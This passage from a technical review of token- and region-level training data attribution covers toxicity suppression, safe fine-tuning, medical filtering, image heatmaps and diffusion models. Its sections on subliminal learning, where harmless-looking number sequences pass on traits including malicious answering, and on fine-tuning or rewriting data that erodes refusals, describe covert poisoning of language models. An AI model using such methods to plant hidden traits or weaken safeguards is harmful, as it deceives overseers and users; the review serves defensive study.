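Ignoring 2% of the tokens during training cut toxicity by almost half, about three-fifths of the reduction from penalising them, and left perplexity unchanged. This is good evidence that the selected tokens taught the model much of its toxicity. It is stronger evidence than the larger reduction from penalising, because ignoring tokens teaches the model nothing new. Deleting half the corpus, chosen by whole-document influence, cut toxicity by only a third, though in a smaller model.

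The experiment doesn't show that influence functions were needed to find the tokens, because it has no control in which training ignores 20 million tokens chosen by a toxicity classifier or a word list. The two filters in the comparison remove whole documents.

The rest of the reduction seems to come from teaching the model to avoid toxic words. Coalson and colleagues defined a "toxicity direction" in Pythia-1B as the difference between the model's average internal activity on toxic and non-toxic prompts. In the ordinary model, adding this direction made the output more toxic and subtracting it made it less so. In the IF-GUIDE model, adding its own toxicity direction had no effect, while subtracting it raised expected maximum toxicity to 1.0. They conclude that the direction in the IF-GUIDE model actively suppresses toxicity, which would not be explained by the model merely having missed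 the toxic text in training.

Penalties are also harder to control. With $\lambda$ above 1, the models repeated tokens endlessly and expected maximum toxicity exceeded 0.80. A likely reason is that $\log p$ has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss by making a selected token less likely. Raising the limit on selected tokens from 2% to 2.5% of the corpus lowered toxicity slightly but increased perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3.

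### The cost of scoring a corpus

Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor. Processing gradients in batches and at lower numerical precision makes this about 2.5 times faster. Computing the scores with a smaller proxy model, Pythia-160M, instead of the larger model further reduces the time to 7.5 hours.

The proxies worked well when Coalson and colleagues tried each of their models as the proxy for the others. Expected maximum toxicity stayed within 0.044 of the result with matching models, and larger proxies weren't consistently better. A developer can reuse the selected tokens to train other models, and needs to score only the new documents when the corpus grows.

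At 7.5 hours per billion tokens, a trillion tokens would take 7,500 processor-hours, which a large developer could afford. But Coalson and colleagues consider the method impractical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Computing influence scores from a model that size would take far too much processing, and their smallest proxy had only about 7.5 times fewer parameters than its target. It is an open question whether a proxy a thousand times smaller than its target would still find the right tokens.

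### Choosing tokens by comparing two models

TOSS, a method from *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), finds harmful tokens without influence functions. It addresses the common problem that fine-tuning a model on a customer's data can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the data looks harmless.

The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model, one on harmful conversations and one on good examples of the customer's task. They then run the customer's dataset through both. The score of a response token $y$ is the difference between its two losses:

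$$S(y) = \log p_{\text{harmful}}(y) - \log p_{\text{useful}}(y).$$

A token scores high if the harmful copy assigns it a much higher probability than the useful copy does. Training then ignores the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in the dataset. Scoring takes two forward passes and no gradients.

The method is closer to IF-GUIDE than it looks. Suppose each copy were only one small training step of size $\eta$ away from the original model. The difference would then be approximately

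$$S(y) \approx \eta\,(\bar g_{\text{harmful}} - \bar g_{\text{useful}})^\top\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y),$$

which is IF-GUIDE's score without the inverse Hessian. In reality the copies train for much longer, so the match is loose. Still, both methods look for tokens that become more likely as a model moves towards the bad behaviour and away from the good one.

Li and colleagues tested TOSS on 90,000 ordinary conversations mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole mixture, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. With Llama-3-8B, the results were:

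| Method | Win rate, harmful requests | Win rate, customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring random tokens | 65% | 48% |
| SEAL, which discards whole examples | 69% | 57% |
| TOSS | 88% | 68% |

The random control is a reason for caution, since ignoring randomly chosen tokens did almost as well on safety as a method designed for the purpose. With Llama-2-7B, however, random selection brought no improvement, while TOSS still won 70% of the safety comparisons.

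Another control supports the use of tokens more directly. The researchers averaged the same scores over each example and discarded the examples with the highest averages. This worked much worse than suppressing individual tokens, perhaps partly because averaging hides a few high-scoring tokens among many low-scoring ones.

However, TOSS also did much worse on safety when it had to ignore the same share of tokens in every response. Li and colleagues attribute this to harmful responses containing far more unsafe tokens than other responses. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from ignoring large parts of the 22,000 harmful responses, which is a different task from finding one bad sentence on an otherwise good page.

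Choosing which tokens to ignore by position alone is a poor substitute for choosing them by score. Fine-tuning changed the models most in the first few tokens of a response, where "I cannot" is replaced by the start of a willing answer. Ignoring the first five tokens of every response during training improved safety somewhat but made the model worse at the customer's task, because those tokens also matter in ordinary answers. Some later tokens also moved the model towards unsafe behaviour, including some that looked innocuous.

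*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that keeps all the data and protects the refusals instead. It compares a safety-trained model with its base model to find words, such as "I", "cannot" and "but", that the safety-trained one favours when answering harmful questions. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's confidence in these words close to its original level.

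In one test, raising the probability of 50 such words reduced successful attacks on a model from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random words had no such effect. This shows that refusals depend on a few output words, but not which training tokens weakened the refusals. A model pushed so strongly towards "I cannot" would probably also refuse harmless requests.

### Filtering pretraining text with a classifier

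Rathi and Radford used a classifier to select medical tokens by meaning. To create its training examples, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into learned features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". The classifier, a small model that reads text in both directions, then learned to reproduce these labels, using a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

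They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. They measured the effect by estimating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder was equivalent to cutting the computing more than 7,000-fold. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold, and the gap between the two methods grew with model size.

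This measure makes token filtering look somewhat more effective than it is, because it tests the model on the same predictions that training deliberately leaves out. The researchers therefore also used medical exam questions, on which the models trained on filtered data scored near chance. These models' scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same, except for a slight drop in biology.

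The experiment also compared hiding medical tokens from the model with ignoring them in training. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text to see how quickly the knowledge would return. Restoring it took roughly four times as much text when the model had never read the tokens as when training had ignored them. A model evidently learns something from tokens even when they serve only as context. In IF-GUIDE's experiment, the model could still learn from the ignored tokens in this way, so hiding them might have reduced toxicity further.

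When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a weak classifier by removing more text, but it also harms the model's other abilities. Influence scores are also noisy, so a developer using them would face the same tradeoff.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter may miss some influential tokens because they do not look medical, and suggest selecting data by influence as a possible next step.

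### Harmless-looking tokens that pass on a trait

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of influence that no reader could spot. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model is told to love owls and then writes sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model trains on the numbers alone and ends up preferring owls. The same procedure can transmit a tendency to give malicious answers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also passed through eight new kinds of training task.

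A few tokens seem to be responsible even for subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier research on divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. For example, after the same run of numbers, a teacher that loves owls might continue with 305 and one that loves cats with 306. Masking these positions in training removes most of the transfer of the trait to the student. This is strong evidence that they cause the transfer, because the masked numbers have no visible connection to owls.

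Suppressing the trait's own token is much less effective. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), training left that token out of the loss, so the student could learn the trait only from how the teacher distributed probability among the other tokens. On neutral prompts, the student still gave the trait token an average probability of 0.51 in a Pythia model and 0.62 in a Qwen model. A model has far more words than internal dimensions, so its representations of different words must overlap. Learning to favour some words can therefore raise the probability of another, such as "owl", even if a filter has removed every mention of owls.

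Finding divergence tokens requires knowing what the teacher would have written with other traits, which a developer with a suspicious dataset usually doesn't know. Gradients might help, but Liu and Dong's team found only a weak signal in individual examples. They scored each number sequence by how much more likely it was under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. This score barely predicted how a single training step on the sequence would move the model towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. They then sorted the sequences into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. Across the groups, the average score correlated with movement towards the trait at 0.77 to 0.85. Many small effects added up, so noise could easily obscure the score for any single token.

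Transfer is also much weaker when the teacher and student are different models, so the same numbers can pass a trait to one model and almost nothing to another. Proxy models worked well for IF-GUIDE because abusive text teaches abuse to any language model, but they may be unreliable for hidden signals of this kind.

The fine-tuning method also matters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) finds that subliminal learning is typically absent when training updates all of a model's parameters. It can become strong when training uses LoRA, which updates far fewer parameters, or explicitly penalises large changes to the model. Masking the same tokens could therefore make a large difference under one training method and none under another.

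Developers may not need to find the tokens. Liu and colleagues instead penalised movement along the direction in which the trait shifts the model's predictions. This reduced malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

### Rewriting influential responses

Removing located data often does little to change a model's behaviour. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that a model had picked up in fine-tuning, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used many standard attribution methods to choose examples, then filtered those examples out and retrained, which had very little effect on most of the habits. Either the methods chose the wrong examples or deleting the right ones wasn't enough.

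Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, separated these two explanations by applying different interventions to the same examples. They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC and 300 queries to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. They kept the training data in the same order in every run, so order couldn't account for any differences.

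In one selected example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response was a confident comparison. A rewrite in favour of abstention kept the question and replaced the response with a statement that the model couldn't answer. Rewrites against abstention replaced cautious responses with ones that encouraged answering.

Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Rewriting moved all four models in the intended direction, much further than rewriting random examples did. The largest gains were on the two kinds of unanswerable question that the queries represented, so the models hadn't simply become more reluctant to answer everything.

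Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests on OLMo2-7B. The table gives scores on one set of harmful prompts, where higher is safer and the unmodified training data led to a score of 0.79. The influential examples are those that the influence scores marked as most helpful to refusing:

| Intervention | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 0.78 | 0.76 |
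| Doubling the weight | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Rewriting to refuse | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting to comply | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Choosing influential examples helped when the new responses were refusals. When they were compliant answers, random examples did almost as much damage on these prompts, so the new text mattered more than which examples received it. On another test, HarmBench, the choice of examples did matter, with scores of 0.42 for influential examples and 0.63 for random ones. The safer model did worse on a test for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, where its score fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

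The training gradient may explain why deletion can have so little effect. Deleting an example removes only that example's gradient, which is small once the model predicts the response well. Rewriting the response adds a new gradient, which can be large because the model doesn't yet predict the new words well. Luo and colleagues therefore warn against using the effect of rewriting to test the influence function's predictions. This effect shows that editing the example is a good way to change the model, which may be true even if the original response did little to cause the behaviour.

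The same caution applies to IF-GUIDE's penalty, which also reverses what the model learns at the selected positions. Luo and colleagues replaced whole responses, so they did not test whether changing only the most influential words would have worked as well.

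## Masking experiments with regions of training images

Images have no ready-made units like the tokens in text. Single pixels mean little, since a brown one could belong to fur, soil or a wooden door. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a region and what to replace it with when they remove it.

The model partly determines how small a region can be. Bacha and George computed heatmaps of training pictures for several networks, including a vision transformer, which cuts each picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels before processing it. The transformer's heatmaps showed the same blocks, often with nearly uniform scores inside each one, so they couldn't outline anything much smaller. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier without such blocks, Bacha and George also computed heatmaps from internal layers. Those from deeper layers were smoother but marked the same object, except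 at the last layer, where the highlight spread well beyond it.

The choice of replacement can also distort a heatmap. A common way to score a pixel is to multiply its value by its gradient, which treats black as the absence of information. A black pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero whatever it shows. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) describes this problem in photographs of dark gorillas. The researchers used DualXDA, a later version of Yolcu and colleagues' method that draws heatmaps on both the training and the test picture, but measured each pixel against the picture's average colour instead of black. They also warn that their heatmaps of a test picture often looked alike whichever training picture they paired it with, because of how the model represents pictures, so several matching maps aren't independent evidence.

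### One training picture, two heatmaps

Bacha and George's heatmap shows how the cosine similarity between the gradients of a training picture and a test picture would change with each pixel of the training picture, averaged over noisy copies. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 on Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object, and computed two maps of a training picture that contained both a person and a dog. The map for a test picture of a dog highlighted the dog, and the map for a test picture of a person highlighted the person. A picture of a cat and a person gave the same kind of result.

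The map therefore changes with the query, as it should. But an ordinary saliency map of the training picture would probably also move from the dog to the person if the label were changed from "dog" to "person". Different maps for two test pictures with the same label would be more convincing, for instance if one dog matched the training dog's ears and another matched its coat.

### Keeping only the highlighted pixels

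Bacha and George also tested their heatmaps by masking. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and trained a small network on 90% of its training set. They kept the other 10% aside and picked 50 test pictures at random. For each test picture they did the following:

1. Find the 20 held-out pictures with the highest gradient cosine, and compute a heatmap of each.
2. Keep the top $k$ per cent of a picture's pixels and replace the rest with the average of the dataset.
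3. Train the network for one step on the masked picture and measure the change in its loss on the test picture.
4. Do the same with a random $k$ per cent of the pixels.

A negative change means that the step helped. The table gives averages over 1,000 pairs of pictures:

| Pixels kept | Change with random pixels | Change with top pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
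| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The highlighted pixels did better than random ones at every masking level up to 60%. At 70% the difference was no longer significant, which is unsurprising because the two masked pictures then share most of their pixels.

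The heatmaps contain some information about which pixels matter, but about half of the difference at 20% arises because the random pixels did harm. A scatter of random pixels on a flat background does not look like a real photograph, and training on it under the label "ship" may disturb the network. Smoothing may also make the highlighted pixels lie closer together, which would make the picture look more natural whether or not those pixels were influential. A fairer control would keep a region of the same shape in a random place, or the region that the heatmap marks for a different test picture.

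The whole picture helped more than any masked version. The top 10% of pixels also helped more than the top 20% or 30%, which would be odd if each pixel contributed independently. A pixel's effect seems to depend on which other pixels are visible, and masking changes that for every pixel.

Bacha and George describe the test as masking and retraining, but a single step is far from a full training run. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in the test loss is approximately

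$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{masked}}),$$

which is minus $\eta$ times the gradient cosine times the lengths of the two gradients. The test therefore mostly checks whether the highlighted pixels preserve the match between gradients from which the heatmap came. It can't show whether that match predicts what a network learns over many thousands of steps. The network had also never trained on the held-out pictures, so the test concerns what they could teach it rather than what they had taught it. Finally, 20 pairs share each test picture, so the 1,000 results aren't independent and the intervals are probably too narrow.

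A stronger test would be to mask the highlighted regions throughout the training set and train a new network. This would resemble the experiments by Coalson and colleagues, in which the located tokens were ignored during training.

### The red square

In another experiment, Bacha and George created mistakes with a known cause. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, then fine-tuned ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to use the square as a sign of sheep and often classified sheep in the test pictures, which had no square, as cows.

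They then looked for the cause with Grad-CAM, a standard saliency method, and with gradient cosine. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test picture. It couldn't have highlighted the square, because the test picture didn't contain one. Gradient cosine ranked training pictures of sheep with squares as the most influential, and the heatmap of the top one marked the square. A person looking through the retrieved pictures would notice the bright red square in the corner of each one even without the heatmap, so the heatmap would be more useful for a subtler cue.

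The researchers trained networks on dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, with a coloured square on anywhere from none to all of the dog pictures. They then added the square to test pictures of ships. As the share of dogs with squares rose, the networks misclassified more of these ships as dogs. For five of the ships at each of 17 shares, the researchers computed heatmaps of the ten training pictures that did most to push the prediction away from "ship". The share of highlighted pixels inside the square also rose as more of the dogs had squares.

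This is good evidence that the maps follow the network's reliance on the square. However, when more dogs have squares, more of the retrieved pictures are likely to have them too, so part of the rise may come from the ranking of whole pictures and not from the heatmaps. The test ships also contained the square, so an ordinary heatmap of the test picture might have found it. The sheep example is therefore the main evidence that training heatmaps have an advantage when the cue is missing from the test picture.

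### Why influence functions did worse

Influence functions gave Bacha and George odd or mislabelled pictures, probably because an influence score grows with the length of the training gradient, and a picture that the network predicts badly usually has a long gradient. Suppose a mislabelled picture has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the test gradient, while a well-matched picture has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. If the test gradient has length 1 and the Hessian is left out, their scores are 2 and 0.9. The mislabelled picture ranks first, and it will probably rank high for many other test pictures too. Gradient cosine ignores length, so it ranks the well-matched picture first.

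The researchers illustrate the difference with the top ten training pictures for one test picture, judged by eye. Gradient cosine's choices look much more sensible, but that doesn't prove they had more effect on the network. A mislabelled picture can distort a model, and a method that ignores gradient length may hide that picture's effect. Gradient cosine, the more specific score, is still a reasonable choice for a heatmap, because a developer learns little from the details of a picture that ranks high for every query.

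### Selecting part of a generated picture

Different parts of an image generator's output may also trace back to different training images. In a generated picture of a cat in the style of graffiti, some training images may have influenced the cat and others the style. Most research on image generators identifies which training images influenced the cat, but not which parts of those images did.

Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, learn to remove noise from pictures. Training adds random noise to a picture, and the model estimates that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the noise and the estimate, summed over the pixels. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

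Because this loss is a sum over pixels, a researcher can restrict it to one region, which isn't possible with a classifier's loss. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, used this to select part of a generated picture as the query:

$$f_m = \sum_i \big\| m \odot (\varepsilon_i - \hat\varepsilon_i) \big\|^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is one sample of added noise, $\hat\varepsilon_i$ is the model's estimate of it, and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. TRAK then ranks whole training images by their influence on $f_m$. The mask divides the model's output, not the training example, just as splitting a language model's output by token does.

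Georgiev's team drew the masks by hand, and in their examples each mask retrieved training pictures relevant to the object inside it. They checked the method by retraining, but only for unmasked queries. Retraining without up to 1,000 of the most influential pictures changed the model's output more than retraining without the most similar-looking ones did.

They also found that some features form during a short part of generation. In one case, the chance that the finished picture would show a horse rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500 of a 1,000-step countdown. Computing influence at those steps can isolate the horse from features that form earlier or later, without a mask.

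Georgiev and colleagues applied masks only to generated pictures, but the loss on a training picture is also a sum over pixels. Masking this loss in the same way would give each region a share of the picture's influence, like a target score for a token.

### Attribution for a concept

A mask can select a cat but not a pencil-drawing style, which covers the whole picture. *Concept-TRAK* instead defines the query by comparing two prompts. To find the training pictures that influenced how the model draws Pikachu in a pencil drawing, it takes the difference between the model's noise estimates for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and for "pencil drawing". The query gradient points towards parameter changes that strengthen this difference. In this example, ordinary TRAK retrieves pencil drawings of other things, while Concept-TRAK retrieves pictures of Pikachu.

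The researchers tested Concept-TRAK on a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles. They had the model generate a red triangle, which was not in the training set, so no single training picture could explain both the colour and the shape. Each method's score was the share of its ten top-ranked training pictures that had the property being traced. Concept-TRAK scored 0.80 for shape and 0.90 for colour. D-TRAK and DAS, which rank training pictures by their influence on the whole generated picture, scored 1.00 for shape and 0.00 for colour.

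In a very similar experiment in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), D-TRAK found the right colour almost every time but the right shape only 1% of the time. Whole-picture methods evidently favour one property, but which one depends on details of the set-up, so a developer couldn't correct for the preference in advance.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CADT, compares the model's internal activity with and without the concept as the model removes noise, and looks for training pictures that produce a similar pattern. In their experiment it scored 92% for shape and 94% for colour. On paintings in five styles, it was much weaker at matching objects. When a generated picture combined an object with a style, 89% of the top ten training pictures had the right style but only 15% had the right object. The other methods scored 3% or less for objects.

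*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead presents a method that learns which of the model's parameters matter most for an image's subject, style or background. For a generated watercolour of the Pokémon character Eevee in a bamboo forest, the subject, style and background weights each retrieve a different group of training images.

These tests mostly count a training picture as correct if it has the right label, so a simple search by label would get full marks. A red circle may well have helped the model draw a red triangle, but the score doesn't show that it did. The benchmark Attribution by Customization comes closer to showing this, because its researchers teach a generator a new concept from a few known pictures and then hide those pictures among 100,000 others. In a test on 48 generated pictures, TRAK ranked 4% of the known pictures in its top ten,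 and *Concept-TRAK* ranked 96%. The last change alone, scaling the gradient at each noise level to the same length, raised *Concept-TRAK*'s share from 56% to 96%. The length of the gradients had hidden much of the useful information, as with mislabelled photographs and influence functions.

All these methods return whole training images. If the top result for Pikachu is a picture of a crowded toy shop, its score doesn't identify the Pikachu toy as the relevant part.

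### Finding the region inside a training picture

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, score small patches of training pictures without using the model at all. Their method builds on a theoretical result about an ideal noise remover that sees only a small patch around each pixel. Its best estimate for that pixel is a weighted average over all patches in the training set. The weight of a training patch $u$ for a noisy patch $x$ is

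$$w(u) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,u\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha)\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\!\big(-\|x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,v\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha)\big)},$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. With little noise, only near-identical patches get much weight. With more noise, many patches share it. Adding up the weights of a training picture's best-matching patches gives its score, and the patches with the highest weights are the highlighted regions.

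The best patch size depended on the noise level. On pictures 32 pixels wide, patches of 5 to 9 pixels worked best at low noise and larger patches worked better at higher noise, so no single region size was right even for one generated picture.

The ranking of whole pictures did surprisingly well. Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 top-ranked pictures from a training set of 5,000, retrained the model and generated the picture again from the same starting noise. The new picture differed from the original by a median distance of 8.4, compared with 7.7 when they used D-TRAK to choose which pictures to remove and 6.7 when they used a search by overall visual similarity.

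No such masking test has been done on the highlighted patches. They necessarily look like parts of the generated picture, because the score measures resemblance. The method also gives the same result for every model trained on the same data, so it can't explain why one model makes a mistake that another avoids. Zhao and colleagues accept this and describe their aim as formalising perceived similarity rather than tracing causes through a model's parameters.

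In *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate detector to trace generated objects to regions of training images. To create examples with known answers, they taught Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, a particular object from one region of one picture, then generated that object in new scenes. Given a generated object and a candidate training picture, the detector learned to draw a box around the source region and to score the true source higher than other pictures.

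On a test with many kinds of object, the detector ranked the true source first only 9.7% of the time, and its box accuracy was 72%. The general-purpose detector it was based on scored 4.9% and 43%. Whole-picture methods often matched the background rather than the object. In one example, a search for the source of a generated bench returned a picture with a tree like the one behind the bench.

The detector does not use the generator's parameters or gradients. It has learned to recognise an object in a new setting, so a match is a good clue to the source when the generator learned the object from a single picture. But a generator learns what an ordinary cat looks like from a huge number of pictures, so finding a similar cat is little help in identifying which of them influenced the output. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the detector handles only objects, so it can't locate the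 source of a texture or a style.

In some experiments, researchers added noise to an image before training the generator on it, then scored the generated objects. In another, they cropped images of ten objects so that each object filled between 5% and 100% of the frame, trained the generator on each crop and scored the generated objects with their detector. These scores rose roughly in line with the object's share of the frame. A generator may therefore learn less from a small region than from a large one, although cropping also removes the background and enlarges the object.

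The detector is also slow. It processes five pictures a second on an older graphics card, so searching 100,000 pictures for one query would take about five and a half hours. Ranking whole pictures is now much faster. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) does it in a few seconds for Stable Diffusion, and *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) does it in milliseconds for the models tested. Nguyen's team suggest using a fast whole-picture method to discard unrelated pictures before running the detector. This could also discard pictures in which only a small region mattered, because a whole-picture score is most likely to miss those.

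## What case studies and a user study found in existing datasets

Faults in existing datasets are harder to confirm than planted ones because nobody knows in advance what the faults are. If a heatmap suggests that a film-review classifier relies on star ratings, a researcher can delete the ratings from some test reviews and see whether the predictions change. That would show whether the model uses ratings, but not which training reviews caused it to. Testing that requires editing the training reviews and retraining the model.

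Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who provide most of the evidence on text, altered only test inputs. Their 2021 results are for classifiers built on BERT. To save computing, they calculated influence from the last layer alone. Grosse and colleagues later found that influence in a large language model is spread about evenly across the layers, so the last layer alone may have missed much of it.

### Ratings in film reviews

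The IMDB dataset contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. Some reviewers include a score such as "8/10", which lets a model get the label right without using the rest of the review. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Subtracting it from 10, so that a 1 became a 9, changed 34%. Giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed 38%. The model therefore used the ratings, although most predictions stayed the same in each test.

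The researchers then counted how often each method placed a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for a test review. Random words did so 1.7% of the time. Feature attribution picks words from the test review itself, while the hybrids pick them from training reviews:

| How the method picks words | From the test review | From training reviews, ranked by similarity | From training reviews, ranked by relative influence |
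|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 64% | 84% | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 78% | 53% | 78% |
| Small word classifier | not applicable | 99% | 48% |

The best hybrids almost always found the ratings, but the choice of variant mattered a lot. The small word classifier did best of all with similarity and worst of all with influence. A developer looking for an unknown fault couldn't tell in advance which combination to trust.

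The hybrids also drew on more text. Each hybrid list pooled words from the top and bottom 10% of the training set (1,000 reviews), while feature attribution used only one review. Feature attribution could have succeeded here because every test review contained a rating, whereas it was bound to fail on the sheep pictures without a red square.

### Suspicious words in hate-speech data

Earlier research had found that hate-speech detectors tend to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American English. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for possible reasons in a collection of 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They trained a classifier on 5,000 of these tweets, then read the most influential ones in full and found nothing obviously wrong.

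They then pooled the highest-scoring words over the misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a hate-speech lexicon. Feature attribution produced the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". The hybrid method produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check these lists, the researchers masked each word in the test tweets that contained it:

| Masked word | Predictions that changed |
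|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% |
| "you" | 13.6% |
| "the" | 12.7% |
| "is" | 12.5% |
| "@" | 10.5% |
| "!" | 7.6% |
| "trash" | 5.0% |
| A random word | 1.8% |

The model seems to rely on words that have little to do with hatred. But the check also supports the list from feature attribution, since masking any of its words changed between 7% and 14% of predictions. Only "white" stands out in favour of the hybrid, and it may not be an artifact. Next to "trash" it forms an insult, so masking it can change the tweet's meaning. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report how many tweets contained each word, so the 33.3% figure could come from only a few tweets.

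None of the listed words is specific to African-American English either. The case study found real quirks in the model but explained little of the bias that prompted the study.

### Word overlap between two sentences

The mistake about the banker in the tall building came from natural language inference, a task in which a model predicts whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. MNLI, a common training set for this task, has 393,000 pairs from ten genres. HANS is a test set built to expose models that rely on word overlap. In its examples, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis follows only half the time.

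One influential training pair has the premise "The red oak tree" and the hypothesis "Red oak yeah". Two of the three words in the hypothesis, "red" and "oak", also occur in the premise. The smallest unit that contains the fault is the pair of sentences, because "oak" adds to the overlap only by appearing in both. Deleting either occurrence removes the match, so a method that credited each occurrence with the effect of deleting it would count the same match twice. Giving each occurrence half the credit would avoid the double counting but understate the effect of deleting one.

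A person can still spot the overlap in a heatmap, but heatmaps of HANS test pairs don't help much. Every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so any highlight in the hypothesis falls on a shared word. Ordinary training pairs also contain words that the sentences don't share, so a highlight on the shared words is informative.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs and examined HANS pairs for which the model wrongly predicted that the hypothesis followed. They counted how often the top-scoring word in a retrieved training pair appeared in both of its sentences:

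| Method | Top word appears in both sentences |
|---|---|
| Random | 16.7% |
| Relative influence, all words weighted equally | 32.0% |
| Hybrids using relative influence | 37.9% to 39.5% |
| Hybrids using similarity | 71.6% to 80.9% |

The influence hybrids seem to beat chance mostly because they retrieve pairs with more overlap. Weighting all the words in those pairs equally already gives 32%, and scoring the words adds only 6 to 8 points. The similarity hybrids do much better and give the best result, but similarity doesn't estimate the effect of training on a pair, so their scores are the weakest evidence of what caused the model's habit.

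Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, had already found that sentence pairs behave differently from single texts. They first checked their influence scores by retraining, again with BERT and 10,000 training examples. Removing the 10% of examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in that prediction by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for natural language inference. Removing a random 10% lowered confidence by 1.7% for sentiment and barely changed it for natural language inference.

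They then tested whether saliency maps and influence scores agree. They deleted one word from a test input, ranked the training examples again, and measured how many of the top 0.1% stayed there. If the two methods agree, deleting the word that most supports the prediction should change the ranking most.

| Deleted word, according to the saliency map | Sentiment: top examples that stayed | Inference: top examples that stayed |
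|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | 65% | 46% |
| Middling | 84% | 79% |
| Most opposed to the prediction | 76% | 33% |

The methods agreed on sentiment, where single words such as "awful" carry much of the meaning. On inference, deleting the most opposed word changed the ranking more. The samples were small (50 test inputs for sentiment and 30 for inference), but the disagreement on inference makes sense if the model's decision depends on how words in the two sentences relate.

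In one HANS pair, the premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most supportive training pairs included "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". This training pair is on an unrelated subject, but its two phrases also share words and partly reverse their order.

To measure this pattern without relying on a few examples, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the whole training set. For a training pair $z$ with influence $I(z)$, the curve predicts the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise:

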